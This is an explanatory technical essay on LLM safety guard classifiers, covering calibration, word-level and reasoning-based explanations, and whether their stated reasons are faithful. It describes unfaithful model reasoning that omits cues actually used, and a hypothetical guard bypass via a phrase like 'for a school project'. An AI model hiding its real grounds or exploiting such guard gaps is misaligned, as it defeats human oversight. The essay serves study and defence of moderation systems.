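Developers can also give more weight to difficult examples within a task. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as p rises:

$$FL(p) = -(1-p)^{\gamma} \log p$$

The developer chooses γ. A value of 2 worked best in that paper, and Raudra uses 3. With γ at 2, the factor has the following effect:

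| Probability given to the correct label | Factor (1 − p)² | Cross-entropy | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 1.204 | 0.590 |

The difficult example's loss is about 11 times the easy one's under cross-entropy and about 560 times under focal loss.

This changes the meaning of the guard's scores. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that a classifier that minimises focal loss perfectly still ranks the labels correctly, so its verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 are as good as possible. But its scores are generally not probabilities. Any score between 0.5 and 1 for the predicted label understates how likely that label is. They also give a formula that recovers the true probability η from the score q, which for two labels is

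$$\eta = \frac{h(q)}{h(q) + h(1-q)}, \qquad h(v) = \frac{v}{(1-v)^{\gamma} - \gamma (1-v)^{\gamma-1}\, v \log v}$$

When γ is 2, a score of 0.80 corresponds to a probability of about 0.98, and a score of 0.25 to about 0.05. An operator who set the threshold at 0.25 to block messages with at least a one-in-four chance of being unsafe would also block messages with a chance as low as about one in twenty.

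The formula assumes pure focal loss and a perfectly trained classifier. Real networks often have the opposite error, with scores that are too extreme, so focal loss can bring their scores closer to true probabilities. Operators therefore have to measure the error on labelled messages.

Recent measurements suggest that they should do so for any guard, whatever its loss. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators and found all six overconfident. Dividing each model's scores by a single fitted constant, called a temperature, before converting them into probabilities cut the error in those probabilities by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. With a temperature of 2, for example, a raw score of 4 gives a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.98.

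Accurate guards can also have unreliable confidence scores. *Safety Reconstructed* ranks Qwen3Guard and WildGuard among the strongest classifiers it tested but finds their confidence less reliable. One exception is a guard that outputs only a label, for which *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an average gap of 4.3% between confidence and accuracy. Applying a single temperature reduced the gap to 1.5%.

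### GLiGuard: a category that can decide the verdict

Two heads on the same encoder can give conflicting results because each has its own weights. Suppose the encoder turns a message into the vector (3, 1). A verdict head with weights (1, −1) gives a score of 2, which means unsafe, while a violence head with weights (−1, 2) gives a score of −1, which means no violence. A guard needs a rule for handling such conflicts.

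*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with an explicit rule. In one pass, its encoder can classify a prompt or response as safe or unsafe, detect whether the response is a refusal, and assign labels from 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies. The task and label names come before the message in the input. After encoding, a small network turns the vector at each label into a score. The training loss is a plain sum of the task losses, plus a term to discourage the overconfidence that the developers saw in early experiments.

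In the version behind the main results, GLiGuard treats a message as unsafe if the safety output is "unsafe" or the category output is anything other than "benign". An operator can therefore tell exactly which outputs produced a block:

| Safety output | Harm category | Reason for the block |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Benign | The safety output alone |
| Safe | Violence | The category alone |
| Unsafe | Violence | Either would have been enough |

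In the first case, there is no category to report. In the second, "the guard classified this message as violent" is a faithful explanation of the last step, because the guard would have allowed the message without that classification. In the third, the category may be correct, but the guard would have blocked the message even without it.

None of these explanations covers how the encoder arrived at the category. Zaratiana and colleagues list harmless prompts that GLiGuard blocked. It classified "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation, and a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hate and discrimination. They attribute such errors to surface cues in the wording. The category helps a reviewer quickly spot the mistake, but the reviewer still has to find out which word or phrase caused it.

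The category labels can also repeat mistakes in the safety labels. People supplied the safety labels in the training data, but GPT-4.1 supplied the categories. It was given only the examples labelled unsafe, was told they were unsafe, and had to choose a category for each. If a person had mislabelled a harmless prompt as unsafe, GPT-4.1 would still have given it a harm category.

Letting the category affect the verdict had mixed results. Averaged over five sets of prompts, it raised F1 (here the average for the safe and unsafe classes) from 87.0 to 87.7. F1 rose by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of clearly harmful prompts, but fell by 4.0 on OpenAI's moderation set, because the extra rule can only block more prompts. Also using the jailbreak output lowered the average to 87.3. The best of the much larger guards in the comparison scored 89.4.

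These comparisons change only the rule applied to one trained network, so they don't show whether learning the categories improved the encoder. The encoder reads the label names together with the message, so a different list of categories might change the safety output. An operator who wants to reproduce a decision to block a message should record both the message and the list.

### LEG: learning to mark unsafe words

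Islam and Surdeanu did train a matching network without the extra task. Their guard, LEG (lightweight explainable guardrail), has one encoder and two linear heads. The prompt head scores a pooled vector to classify the prompt, and the word head scores each token's vector to mark words as safe or unsafe. The base version has 86 million parameters and the large version has 304 million.

Existing datasets label whole prompts, so Islam and Surdeanu had GPT-4o-mini label individual words. Language models tend to accept the assumption in a leading question, so the researchers asked about each prompt twice, once why it was safe and once why it was unsafe. They kept the answers only if GPT-4o-mini rejected the false assumption and accepted the true one. They then used only the words that appeared in both answers. For a request to hack into an account and steal personal data, one answer listed "hack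 into" and "steal personal data", and the other listed "hack", "steal personal data" and "account", so the final labels were "hack" and "steal personal data".

The method produced word labels for 65.7% of prompts in AEGIS2.0, 66.7% in WildGuardMix and 85.8% in ToxicChat. For the rest, LEG learned only from the verdict. LEG needs few word labels. With 20% of AEGIS2.0 labelled, the base version's word F1 was 73.9, compared with 76.6 using all available labels.

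LEG balances the two tasks with learned uncertainty weights. Within each task, it multiplies the cross-entropy for an example by

$$1 + \delta\,(1-p)^{\gamma}$$

δ measures how one-sided a word's use is in the training data. If "kill" appears 90 times in unsafe contexts and 10 times in safe ones, δ is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8. With γ at 2, if LEG gives the correct label for an unsafe "kill" a probability of 0.3, the loss for that word is multiplied by 1.39, compared with 1.008 at a probability of 0.9.

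In the question about killing a computer process, "kill" has its less common meaning, so δ is zero and the word gets the ordinary loss. The extra term therefore reinforces a word's usual meaning but not exceptions to it. Islam and Surdeanu compared LEG with and without this term and focal loss in 36 settings. The full loss did better in 22, including 17 of the 24 where the training and test data came from different datasets.

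### Whether marking words improved the verdict

The table gives verdict F1 for the unsafe class, averaged over three random seeds. "Plain" is the same network trained without explanations.

| Trained on | Tested on | Plain base | LEG-base | Plain large | LEG-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | AEGIS2.0 | 87.37 | 86.56 | 87.37 | 87.54 |
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 74.96 | 75.56 | 76.71 | 79.04 |
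| AEGIS2.0 | ToxicChat | 57.14 | 67.59 | 61.24 | 69.98 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 81.11 | 82.07 | 81.45 | 81.59 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 87.23 | 86.87 | 87.08 | 87.74 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 57.86 | 55.30 | 59.30 | 61.67 |
| ToxicChat | AEGIS2.0 | 72.78 | 78.55 | 75.83 | 78.03 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 65.08 | 66.70 | 66.30 | 67.52 |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 76.57 | 68.67 | 74.51 | 78.58 |

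LEG-large did better than its plain counterpart in all nine settings, but several of the gains are too small to distinguish from chance. For instance, the gain from 81.45 to 81.59 is smaller than the variation between seeds. Three gains clearly exceed that variation. Two came when LEG-large was trained on AEGIS2.0 and tested on another dataset, and the third came when it was trained and tested on ToxicChat.

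The largest gain, from 61.24 to 69.98, seems to come mostly from the word labels. In a single run without focal loss and the δ term, LEG-large still scored 68.44 in that setting.

LEG-base scored lower than the plain network in four of the nine settings. The gap was largest when both were trained and tested on ToxicChat, where LEG-base scored 68.67 and the plain network 76.57. LEG-base caught 89.5% of the unsafe prompts there, but only 54.1% of the prompts it blocked were unsafe. Islam and Surdeanu tuned its threshold, which raised its score to 75, still below the untuned plain network. An extra task seems able to interfere with the main one, and here the effect was worse in the smaller network.

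Networks that also marked words often blocked fewer harmless questions containing alarming words. On XSTest, the plain large network trained on AEGIS2.0 blocked 33.6% of harmless prompts, while LEG-large blocked 22.0%. For the networks trained on WildGuardMix, the figures were 6.4% and 1.6%. But LEG-base trained on AEGIS2.0 blocked 40.0%, 1.2 points more than its plain counterpart.

These results are good evidence that a large encoder can learn something useful about context from word labels. LEG-large therefore counts against the idea that providing explanations always reduces accuracy, if the words it marks really do explain its classifications.

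### What the comparison with SHAP and LIME measures

When trained and tested on AEGIS2.0, LEG-large scored 79.60 for its word labels, compared with 45.94 for SHAP and 31.74 for LIME. A separate network trained only to mark words scored 69.53, so learning the verdict as well seems to have helped LEG mark words. This benefit disappeared when LEG-large was trained on ToxicChat and tested on WildGuardMix, where it scored 38.07 and the separate network scored 47.89.

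All these scores measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini's labels. GPT-4o-mini chose the words without access to LEG, so the labels describe what makes a prompt unsafe in GPT-4o-mini's judgement, which may differ from what made a particular guard block it.

A faithful explanation can therefore score badly. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", so a faithful explanation would mark it. A language model asked which words show that a post is about atheism would probably leave it out, and the explanation would lose points for revealing the classifier's fault. SHAP's low score could mean that SHAP explained the guard poorly, or that it correctly identified words the guard relied on but GPT-4o-mini would not have chosen.

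Islam and Surdeanu also applied SHAP and LIME to the plain network, not to LEG, so the two methods might have picked different words from LEG because the networks use different words. They also had to turn both methods' scores into safe or unsafe labels, using a cut-off tuned to fit GPT-4o-mini's labels, whereas LEG had trained on such labels directly.

A check against human judgement has a similar limit. One annotator marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each dataset. Against those marks, LEG-large scored 66.11 on AEGIS2.0, well above GPT-4o-mini's 53.28, though the two were about equal on ToxicChat. This suggests that LEG's explanations are often plausible to a person, but it doesn't show that they are faithful to how the model classified the prompt.

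### Whether the marked words decided the verdict

The verdict doesn't pass through the word labels. Each of LEG's heads has two outputs, safe and unsafe, and the difference between them can serve as a single score. The two scores are then

$$s_{\text{verdict}} = b + \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,(w \cdot h_t), \qquad s_{\text{word},t} = c + u \cdot h_t$$

The attention weights a_t and the prompt head's weights w appear only in the first, and the word head's weights u appear only in the second. A developer could replace u so that LEG marked "please" in every message without changing any verdict.

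Training the two heads on a shared encoder can make them more likely to agree, because a vector that helps one head mark "kill" as unsafe may also help the other block the message. Islam and Surdeanu say that sharing the encoder ensures a strong alignment between verdicts and explanations. The equations don't guarantee that alignment, so the claim needs to be tested in an experiment.

To test this, they took the words that LEG marked as unsafe in each prompt, ranked them by LEG's confidence, masked the top one, two or three, and recomputed the verdict. The table gives the F1 of LEG-large's verdicts in five of their nine settings, each from a single run.

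| Trained on | Tested on | No words hidden | One hidden | Two hidden | Three hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | AEGIS2.0 | 87.75 | 66.11 | 50.31 | 37.80 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 81.56 | 72.29 | 59.75 | 47.05 |
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 78.68 | 72.44 | 67.15 | 61.86 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 87.97 | 83.91 | 80.15 | 77.68 |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 79.76 | 70.94 | 63.23 | 56.84 |

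Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG's explanations are faithful, but the results on AEGIS2.0 fit that conclusion much better than those on WildGuardMix. Suppose that precision and recall both start at 88% and that hiding words doesn't change how many safe messages LEG blocks. With the three words it marked most confidently hidden, the guard trained and tested on AEGIS2.0 would go from blocking 88 of 100 unsafe messages to blocking about 26. The guard trained and tested on WildGuardMix would still block about 71, so those three words weren't necessary for most of its correct blocks.

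The difference seems to come largely from the test prompts, since both guards lost far more on AEGIS2.0 than on WildGuardMix. WildGuardMix includes subtle and adversarial requests, whose harm may be spread over many words. LEG may also have marked more than three words in some prompts, and the remaining marked words could have kept the prompt blocked.

Even the large drops are hard to interpret. Hiding "kill" in "How to kill someone?" leaves a question that nobody could confidently call unsafe, though the test still counts it as such. Almost any reasonable guard would change its verdict, regardless of which words its explanation marked. A fixed list of violent words might pass the same test without containing any information about LEG.

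The experiment needs a comparison that hides the same number of other words, chosen at random, but neither the paper nor its appendices report one. If that lowered F1 nearly as much as hiding LEG's choices, the drops would mostly reflect damage to the text. A stricter comparison would hide the words the separate word network chooses, since that network has no connection to LEG's verdict. If hiding LEG's choices lowered F1 no more than this, the word head would be good at finding harmful words, but its choices would not show anything specific about how LEG decides.

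Explanations matter most when the guard is wrong, but the evidence is weakest in those cases. Islam and Surdeanu didn't evaluate the word labels on XSTest because it has no reference labels for words. They could still have run their masking test on the harmless prompts that LEG blocked, since masking doesn't require reference labels. F1 for the unsafe class also can't show whether the marked words explain those mistakes, because masking the words that caused a false block would raise F1, not lower it.

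An operator can still test individual blocks. LEG is fast enough for the software to hide the marked words and run LEG again whenever a user complains. If LEG then allows the message, those words were necessary for the block, at least in that wording. If LEG still blocks the message, the operator can rank the tokens by their contributions to the verdict score, a_t(w · h_t). These contributions also reflect neighbouring words, but unlike the word labels, they are part of the calculation that produced the verdict.

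## Whether written reasoning gives the real grounds of a verdict

A reasoning guard is a language model that writes an argument about a message and then a verdict. It generates text one token at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it, so reasoning that comes first can influence the verdict. But the guard can still read the message when it reaches the verdict, so it may also ignore what it has just written. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, sets this out as a probability. With x for the message, r for the reasoning and y for the verdict, it comes to

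$$P(r, y \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\; P(y \mid x, r)$$

The reasoning affects the verdict only if the last factor changes with r. If the guard is equally likely to block "How to kill a computer process?" whatever reasoning it has written, that reasoning has no effect on the verdict, however sensible it sounds.

### How GuardReasoner learns to reason

GuardReasoner, which Liu and colleagues introduced in January 2025, reads a prompt and a chatbot's response. It writes a few reasoning steps, then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. To create the training data, GPT-4o was given the correct labels and wrote about 127,000 chains of reasoning, averaging 3.6 steps each. Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters then learned to reproduce both the steps and the labels.

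In a second stage, the trained model answers each example several times with some randomness. Liu and colleagues keep the examples it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others, and train it to prefer a right answer, along with its reasoning, to a wrong one. An answer counts as right if its labels are right, even if its reasoning is poor. Neither stage checks whether the verdict depended on the reasoning.

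To show that the explanations are useful, Liu and colleagues took cases in which GuardReasoner disagreed with the benchmarks' labels and asked three people to label them again after seeing its verdicts and explanations. With the corrected labels, the largest model's average F1 on prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while Llama Guard 3's rose only from 68.5 to 69.4. The explanations may well have helped the annotators find real labelling mistakes. But the annotators reviewed only cases that had counted as GuardReasoner's errors, so their corrections could only raise its score, and reading its explanations first may have swayed them. The experiment is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but it doesn't test whether they are faithful.

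### ARBITER's two readings and its quoted evidence

A model that has already been given the correct label will usually argue only for that label. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (July 2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, try to avoid this with ARBITER, a guard built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. ARBITER writes the strongest case that a prompt is safe and the strongest case that it is unsafe, each in at most 24 tokens, and then compares them in at most 40. It then names the winning side, outputs a label and, if the label is "unsafe", quotes the words that make the prompt unsafe. For the process question, the safe reading might be that the user wants to close a frozen program, and the unsafe reading that the user wants to sabotage someone else's computer.

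The Llama model writes the reasoning in its own training examples without access to the correct labels, but the winner and label that follow are always correct. Where the model's comparison favoured the wrong side, the example therefore teaches ARBITER to argue for one verdict and give the other. An extra loss term pulls the comparison towards the correct side, but it has a fifth of the label's weight.

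Two annotators checked 200 of ARBITER's outputs on AEGIS2.0, half for safe prompts and half for unsafe ones. The comparison agreed with the final label in about 85% of cases. The named winner matched the label in 99.5%, so nearly all the mismatches arose between the comparison and the named winner. Some of these comparisons may not have favored either side, because about 15% of the outputs also failed to carry out all three reasoning steps as intended.

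The written comparison was correct in about 80% of cases. On the full test set, ARBITER blocked 13.5% of safe prompts and missed 14.0% of unsafe ones, so about 86% of its verdicts would be correct on an evenly split sample. If the 200 prompts are typical, at least 6% of the verdicts were right even though the comparison was wrong or undecided. In those cases, ARBITER can't have reached its verdict by following its written conclusion.

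The quoted phrases need a separate test. ARBITER outputs them after the label, so the quotation itself can't have influenced the label, but the quoted words in the prompt could have. Islam and colleagues took unsafe prompts that ARBITER had correctly blocked, deleted the first one, two, three or all of the quoted phrases, and ran the guard again. For N prompts, they measured the average fall in the probability of "unsafe", which they call comprehensiveness:

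$$\text{Comp}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(p_i^{0} - p_i^{c}\right)$$

Here p_i⁰ is the probability for the original prompt i, and p_iᶜ is the probability after deletion c. The table gives the average probability of "unsafe" in five of the nine settings.

| Trained on | Tested on | Nothing deleted | One phrase | Two | Three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | AEGIS2.0 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
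| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The fall averaged 0.53 across the four deletions and all nine settings. Islam and colleagues conclude that the phrases are faithful, but the evidence is much stronger on AEGIS2.0 than on WildGuardMix, as it is for LEG's word labels. The guard trained and tested on WildGuardMix still gave an average probability of 0.56 after every phrase it had quoted was deleted, which means that much of what made it block those prompts was in words it hadn't quoted.

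Like LEG's test, this one doesn't compare deleting the phrases with deleting other words at random, and it can't show whether the phrases explain wrong blocks. It also doesn't test the written reasoning. Islam and colleagues report no experiment that changes the two readings or the comparison and then checks whether the verdict changes.

### How ConsisGuard measures consistency

When ARBITER's comparison and verdict disagree, a reviewer can see the problem by reading the output. Wang and colleagues built ConsisGuard, published in May 2026, to make such disagreements rarer. They call the error under-enforcement when a guard's reasoning describes harm but the guard labels the message safe, and over-enforcement when the reasoning supports allowing the message but the guard blocks it.

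A language model acts as judge and marks each output for policy grounding, S_pg (whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly), and decision entailment, S_de (whether the verdict follows from the reasoning). The judge's instructions for decision entailment set a scale from 1 to 10 and reserve the marks from 1 to 3 for severe contradictions. The consistency score is a weighted average:

$$S_{\text{pec}} = \lambda S_{\text{pg}} + (1-\lambda) S_{\text{de}}$$

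Suppose a guard correctly applies the policy to the process question, concludes that the question is harmless and then blocks it. It might get 9 for grounding and 2 for entailment, which gives 5.5 if the two marks have equal weight.

The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote ConsisGuard's training arguments after being given the correct verdicts. Wang and colleagues discarded examples with low consistency scores and trained Qwen models with three and seven billion parameters on the rest. The next stage identifies the attention heads that matter most for writing the reasoning and those that matter most for the verdict, and sums each group's average activations into a vector. The loss then penalises the guard if these two vectors, or the difference between them, move away from the values seen in highly consistent examples. This is meant to stop the guard from learning to write good arguments while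 reaching its verdicts some other way.

Wang and colleagues report that both failures became less common when they filtered the training examples, and rarer still after the stage that works on activations. They show the failure rates only in a chart, without figures in the text, but they do give average consistency scores, shown here for the seven-billion-parameter model on prompts.

| Version | Average F1 | Average consistency score |
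|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.94 | 8.02 |
| Without the filtered reasoning examples | 75.90 | 9.13 |
| Without the stage on activations | 81.10 | 9.11 |
| ConsisGuard | 81.58 | 9.39 |

Two of these versions have almost the same consistency score but differ by more than five points in F1. A guard can therefore reason consistently to the wrong verdict. The average is also a poor measure of how often serious contradictions occur. If 5% of outputs scored 2 and the rest scored 9.8, the average would still be 9.41.

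The judge is fallible too. In another comparison in the same paper, the untrained model has the same F1 but scores 8.39 instead of 8.02. That difference of 0.37 is larger than the 0.28 gain from the stage on activations. Wang and colleagues accept that the scores may reflect the judge's biases and that more human checking would help. They also used the score to choose the training examples, so ConsisGuard may have learned to write what the judge scores highly. A version trained with a standard preference method scored higher for consistency, at 9.65, but had a lower F1 of 80.69.

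ConsisGuard averages an F1 of 81.58 on five sets of prompts, against 80.82 for the eight-billion-parameter GuardReasoner. (Liu and colleagues report an average of 81.09 for GuardReasoner, but over six sets.) The two guards start from different language models, which may account for the lead. When Wang and colleagues applied their method to Llama 3.1 8B, the model behind GuardReasoner, it scored 80.59. Training for consistency doesn't seem to make a guard less accurate, but whether it makes one more accurate than GuardReasoner depends on the base model.

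### Why a consistent trace may still be unfaithful

Suppose a guard blocks every message that contains "kill". For "How to kill someone?", it writes that the policy forbids help with violence, that the user asks for such help, and that the message is therefore unsafe. A judge could give full marks to both the reasoning and the verdict, because the reasoning applies the policy correctly and the verdict follows from it. But the guard blocked the message only because it contained "kill", and this fault will show only when the guard receives a harmless question, such as how to kill a computer process.

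*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tests reasoning for causal influence as well as consistency. It inserts an argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning and lets the model continue. The model counts as faithful on a problem only if its output is consistent both with and without the inserted argument, and if the insertion changes the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer. Across twelve open reasoning models and 7,186 problems, 49.7% of outputs failed, mostly because they were inconsistent. Failures were concentrated in mathematics and code and were less common in law, which is closer to applying a safety policy. However, none of the twelve models is a guard. The standard is also strict, because a model that ignores the bad argument without comment and answers correctly counts as unfaithful.

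Na tested a reasoning guard differently, by regenerating its reasoning for the same message and checking whether the verdict changed. It changed for only about 5% of inputs. Na also trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the guard's hidden vectors, and found that the classifier was almost as confident early in the reasoning as at the end. Na takes both results as signs that the guard's verdict is fixed before it writes the reasons.

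The repeated sampling is weaker evidence than it seems that the verdict doesn't depend on the written reasoning. Suppose the verdict always follows the argument, and 97% of the arguments a guard writes about a message favour blocking. Sampling a new argument would then change a blocking verdict only about 3% of the time, even though the verdict depends entirely on the reasoning. Inserting an argument for the opposite side, as Han and colleagues do, would show whether the verdict follows the argument, but neither Islam and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report such a test for their guards.

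An early verdict doesn't rule out a role for the reasoning either. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) studied a fact-checking language model that can fill in the words of its answer in any order. The model usually produced a verdict within the first few steps and wrote the justification afterwards. But when the researchers gave it corrupted justifications, its accuracy fell sharply, to 57.3%, so the model was still using the justification after it had reached a verdict.

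Accuracy is another source of evidence, because reasoning that never affects the verdict can't improve it. Liu and colleagues' smallest GuardReasoner model had an average F1 of 81.0 after the first stage of reasoning training, compared with 74.7 for a version trained on the labels alone. Na repeated the comparison with a Llama model of the same size and GuardReasoner's own data, keeping the rest of the training the same. Averaged over three seeds, F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Na's version without reasoning scored much higher than Liu and colleagues', so part of the original gain may have come from a weak baseline.

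In Islam and colleagues' experiments with an ordinary loss, ARBITER's style of reasoning lowered F1 in eight of nine settings compared with no reasoning. With a loss that stops the long reasoning text from outweighing the label, it raised F1 in eight of nine. They don't report a guard trained with an equivalent loss but no reasoning, so the improvement may come from the loss rather than the reasoning. Equal accuracy with and without reasoning wouldn't prove that the reasoning has no effect, since it could correct some verdicts and make as many others wrong.

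### What explanations leave out and what they predict

Doubts about written reasoning go back to tests with planted hints. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that language models' step-by-step explanations can be systematically unfaithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers run this kind of test. They add a hidden cue that pushes the model towards an answer, then check whether its explanation mentions the cue. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a later study in which models mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20% of cases.

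Mayne and colleagues point out that newer models fall for such cues less often, so the tests reveal less than they used to. They propose asking whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Another language model sees a question and the tested model's answer, and predicts its answer to a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. If A is the share of correct predictions, the measure, called normalized simulatability gain, is

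$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If the explanation raises correct predictions from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 30%. A gain of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it made predictions less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions came from tables of data, such as patient records, and the records in a pair differed in at most two features. Every tested model's explanations helped the predicting models, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The result also held when those models saw the reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

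These gains don't all come from a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other families. Most of the benefit may therefore come from a sensible account of why any model would give that answer. The drop suggests, though, that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that another model's explanations lack.

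About 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue straight.

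The gain was smallest for moral dilemmas of this kind, at 6.0%, and largest for diabetes predictions, at 42.8%. Judging whether a message is harmful may be more like the dilemmas, but Mayne and colleagues did not test any guards. Their measure is also an average over ordinary questions, so a high score would not rule out the exceptions that attackers look for.

The older and newer findings are compatible because an explanation can help people predict most decisions and still omit an influence that matters in a few. Suppose a guard allows a dangerous request because it begins with "for a school project", but the guard's reasoning covers only the chemistry. A reviewer who reads that reasoning may be able to predict how the guard will treat other chemistry questions, but won't learn about the phrase, which an attacker could reuse.

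### What a reviewer can infer from a trace

If a guard blocks the process question and writes that the user wants to hurt someone, the reviewer can reverse the block because the written reasoning is based on a misreading of the question, whether or not that reasoning caused the verdict. If the guard writes that the question is harmless but blocks it anyway, the reviewer also learns that the verdict didn't follow the written conclusion, and should look elsewhere for the cause.

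The reviewer can't conclude from the trace that misreading "kill" caused the block, or that factors missing from the trace had no influence. A developer who added training examples about the meaning of "kill" might therefore fix the wrong fault.

An operator who runs the guard on their own machines can test this by replacing its reasoning with a statement that "kill" here means stopping a program, then having the guard produce only the verdict. If it still blocks the question, correcting the misreading wasn't enough. If it allows the question, the reasoning can change the verdict, but the guard may be repeating whatever conclusion comes before it. To check for that, the operator can use the same statement as the reasoning for a plainly harmful request. If the guard allows that request too, it is following the statement without checking it against the message.

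## Who needs a reason for a block, and what kind

Reviewers and engineers aren't the only people who need a reason for a block. Users and auditors do too, and what counts as a good reason depends on who receives it. If a guard wrongly blocks "How to kill a computer process?", the operator could offer any of these:

- a category label: "Violence"
- highlighted words: "kill"
- a policy clause: "We do not help anyone injure or kill a person"
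- the nearest allowed wording: "How to stop a computer process?"

### Four people with different tasks

A blocked user needs to be able to rephrase the question or contest the block. For rephrasing, showing the nearest allowed wording is best because it lets the user get an answer at once. Highlighting a word is almost as good, since most people can think of a synonym. For contesting the block, citing the policy clause is better, because the user can point out that a process isn't a person. A user whose account is at risk after several blocks may care more about contesting them, because rephrasing doesn't clear the record.

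The human reviewer must confirm or overturn the block. The reviewer can see the message, and hardly needs a reason when it is a six-word question. In a forty-page document, highlighted words show the reviewer where to look, and the clause identifies the rule to apply. The allowed wording is much less useful here because it shows how the guard treats a different question, while the reviewer has to decide whether the policy permits this one.

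The engineer must find the pattern behind the mistake and fix it, which takes a faithful explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that an unfaithful explanation can hide the source of an error and misdirect the correction. The highlighted "kill" gives the engineer a hypothesis to test on "kill the engine" and "kill time". The allowed wording is stronger evidence, because it differs from the blocked question by one word and anyone with access to the guard can run both. The policy clause could mislead the engineer into adding training examples about violence when the guard's problem is with one word.

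The outside auditor must look at many blocks together to check the operator's conduct against its policy. Category labels help with this because they are easy to count. If a tenth of the blocks for violence turn out to be programming questions, the auditor has found a fault that no single user could see. The policy clauses show whether the operator had a rule for each block. But messages that the guard let through come with no reason, so the auditor also needs records and tests.

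These tasks call for different tests of a highlight. Comprehensiveness, which Islam and colleagues used on ARBITER, measures how far the score falls without the highlighted words. Sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when the guard sees only those words. Suppose a guard blocks any message containing "kill" or "attack", and a programmer asks how to kill a process that may be part of an attack. Highlighting "kill" passes the sufficiency test because that word alone triggers a block. It fails the comprehensiveness test because "attack" still triggers a block when "kill" is removed. The highlight gives the engineer accurate information about the guard, but a user who replaces only "kill" will be blocked again.

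Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the meaning of "faithful" alone does not determine which measure is right, and that the choice has to be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

### What happened when moderators got explanations

The best evidence on reviewers comes from social media. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each: 800 with no explanation, 800 with a description of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with phrases tagged by role, such as the target of the abuse or a dehumanising comparison. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions and which block of posts appeared in each.

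| | Rule description | Tagged phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 s | −1.34 s |
| Moderators who became faster | 20% | 36% |
| Moderators with no significant change | 52% | 52% |
| Moderators who became slower | 28% | 12% |
| Said they used the explanations consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Said they looked only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Said they ignored them | 12% | 8% |

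Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average, so the tags saved 7.4% of their time, or about 22 minutes per thousand posts. The rule descriptions had no detectable effect. These moderators already knew the policy well, and Calabrese and colleagues expected explanations to matter more to people who had only recently learned it. The three moderators who were slower with tags had all started with the tagged posts. They may have been slower because they were still getting used to the posts, which differed from their normal work.

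The tags made moderators faster but not measurably more accurate. To imitate a classifier that makes mistakes, the researchers used a set in which 10% of the posts broke no rule and another 10% broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation. Accuracy didn't change significantly on these posts either, so the study found no sign that the explanations misled the moderators.

The other explanations came from human annotations that the researchers had improved by hand. They left out the best published model for producing such tags, which had an F1 of about 53%, because its frequent errors would have hidden the value of correct explanations. The saving of 1.34 seconds therefore shows how much time good explanations can save, not how much a guard's own output would have saved at the time.

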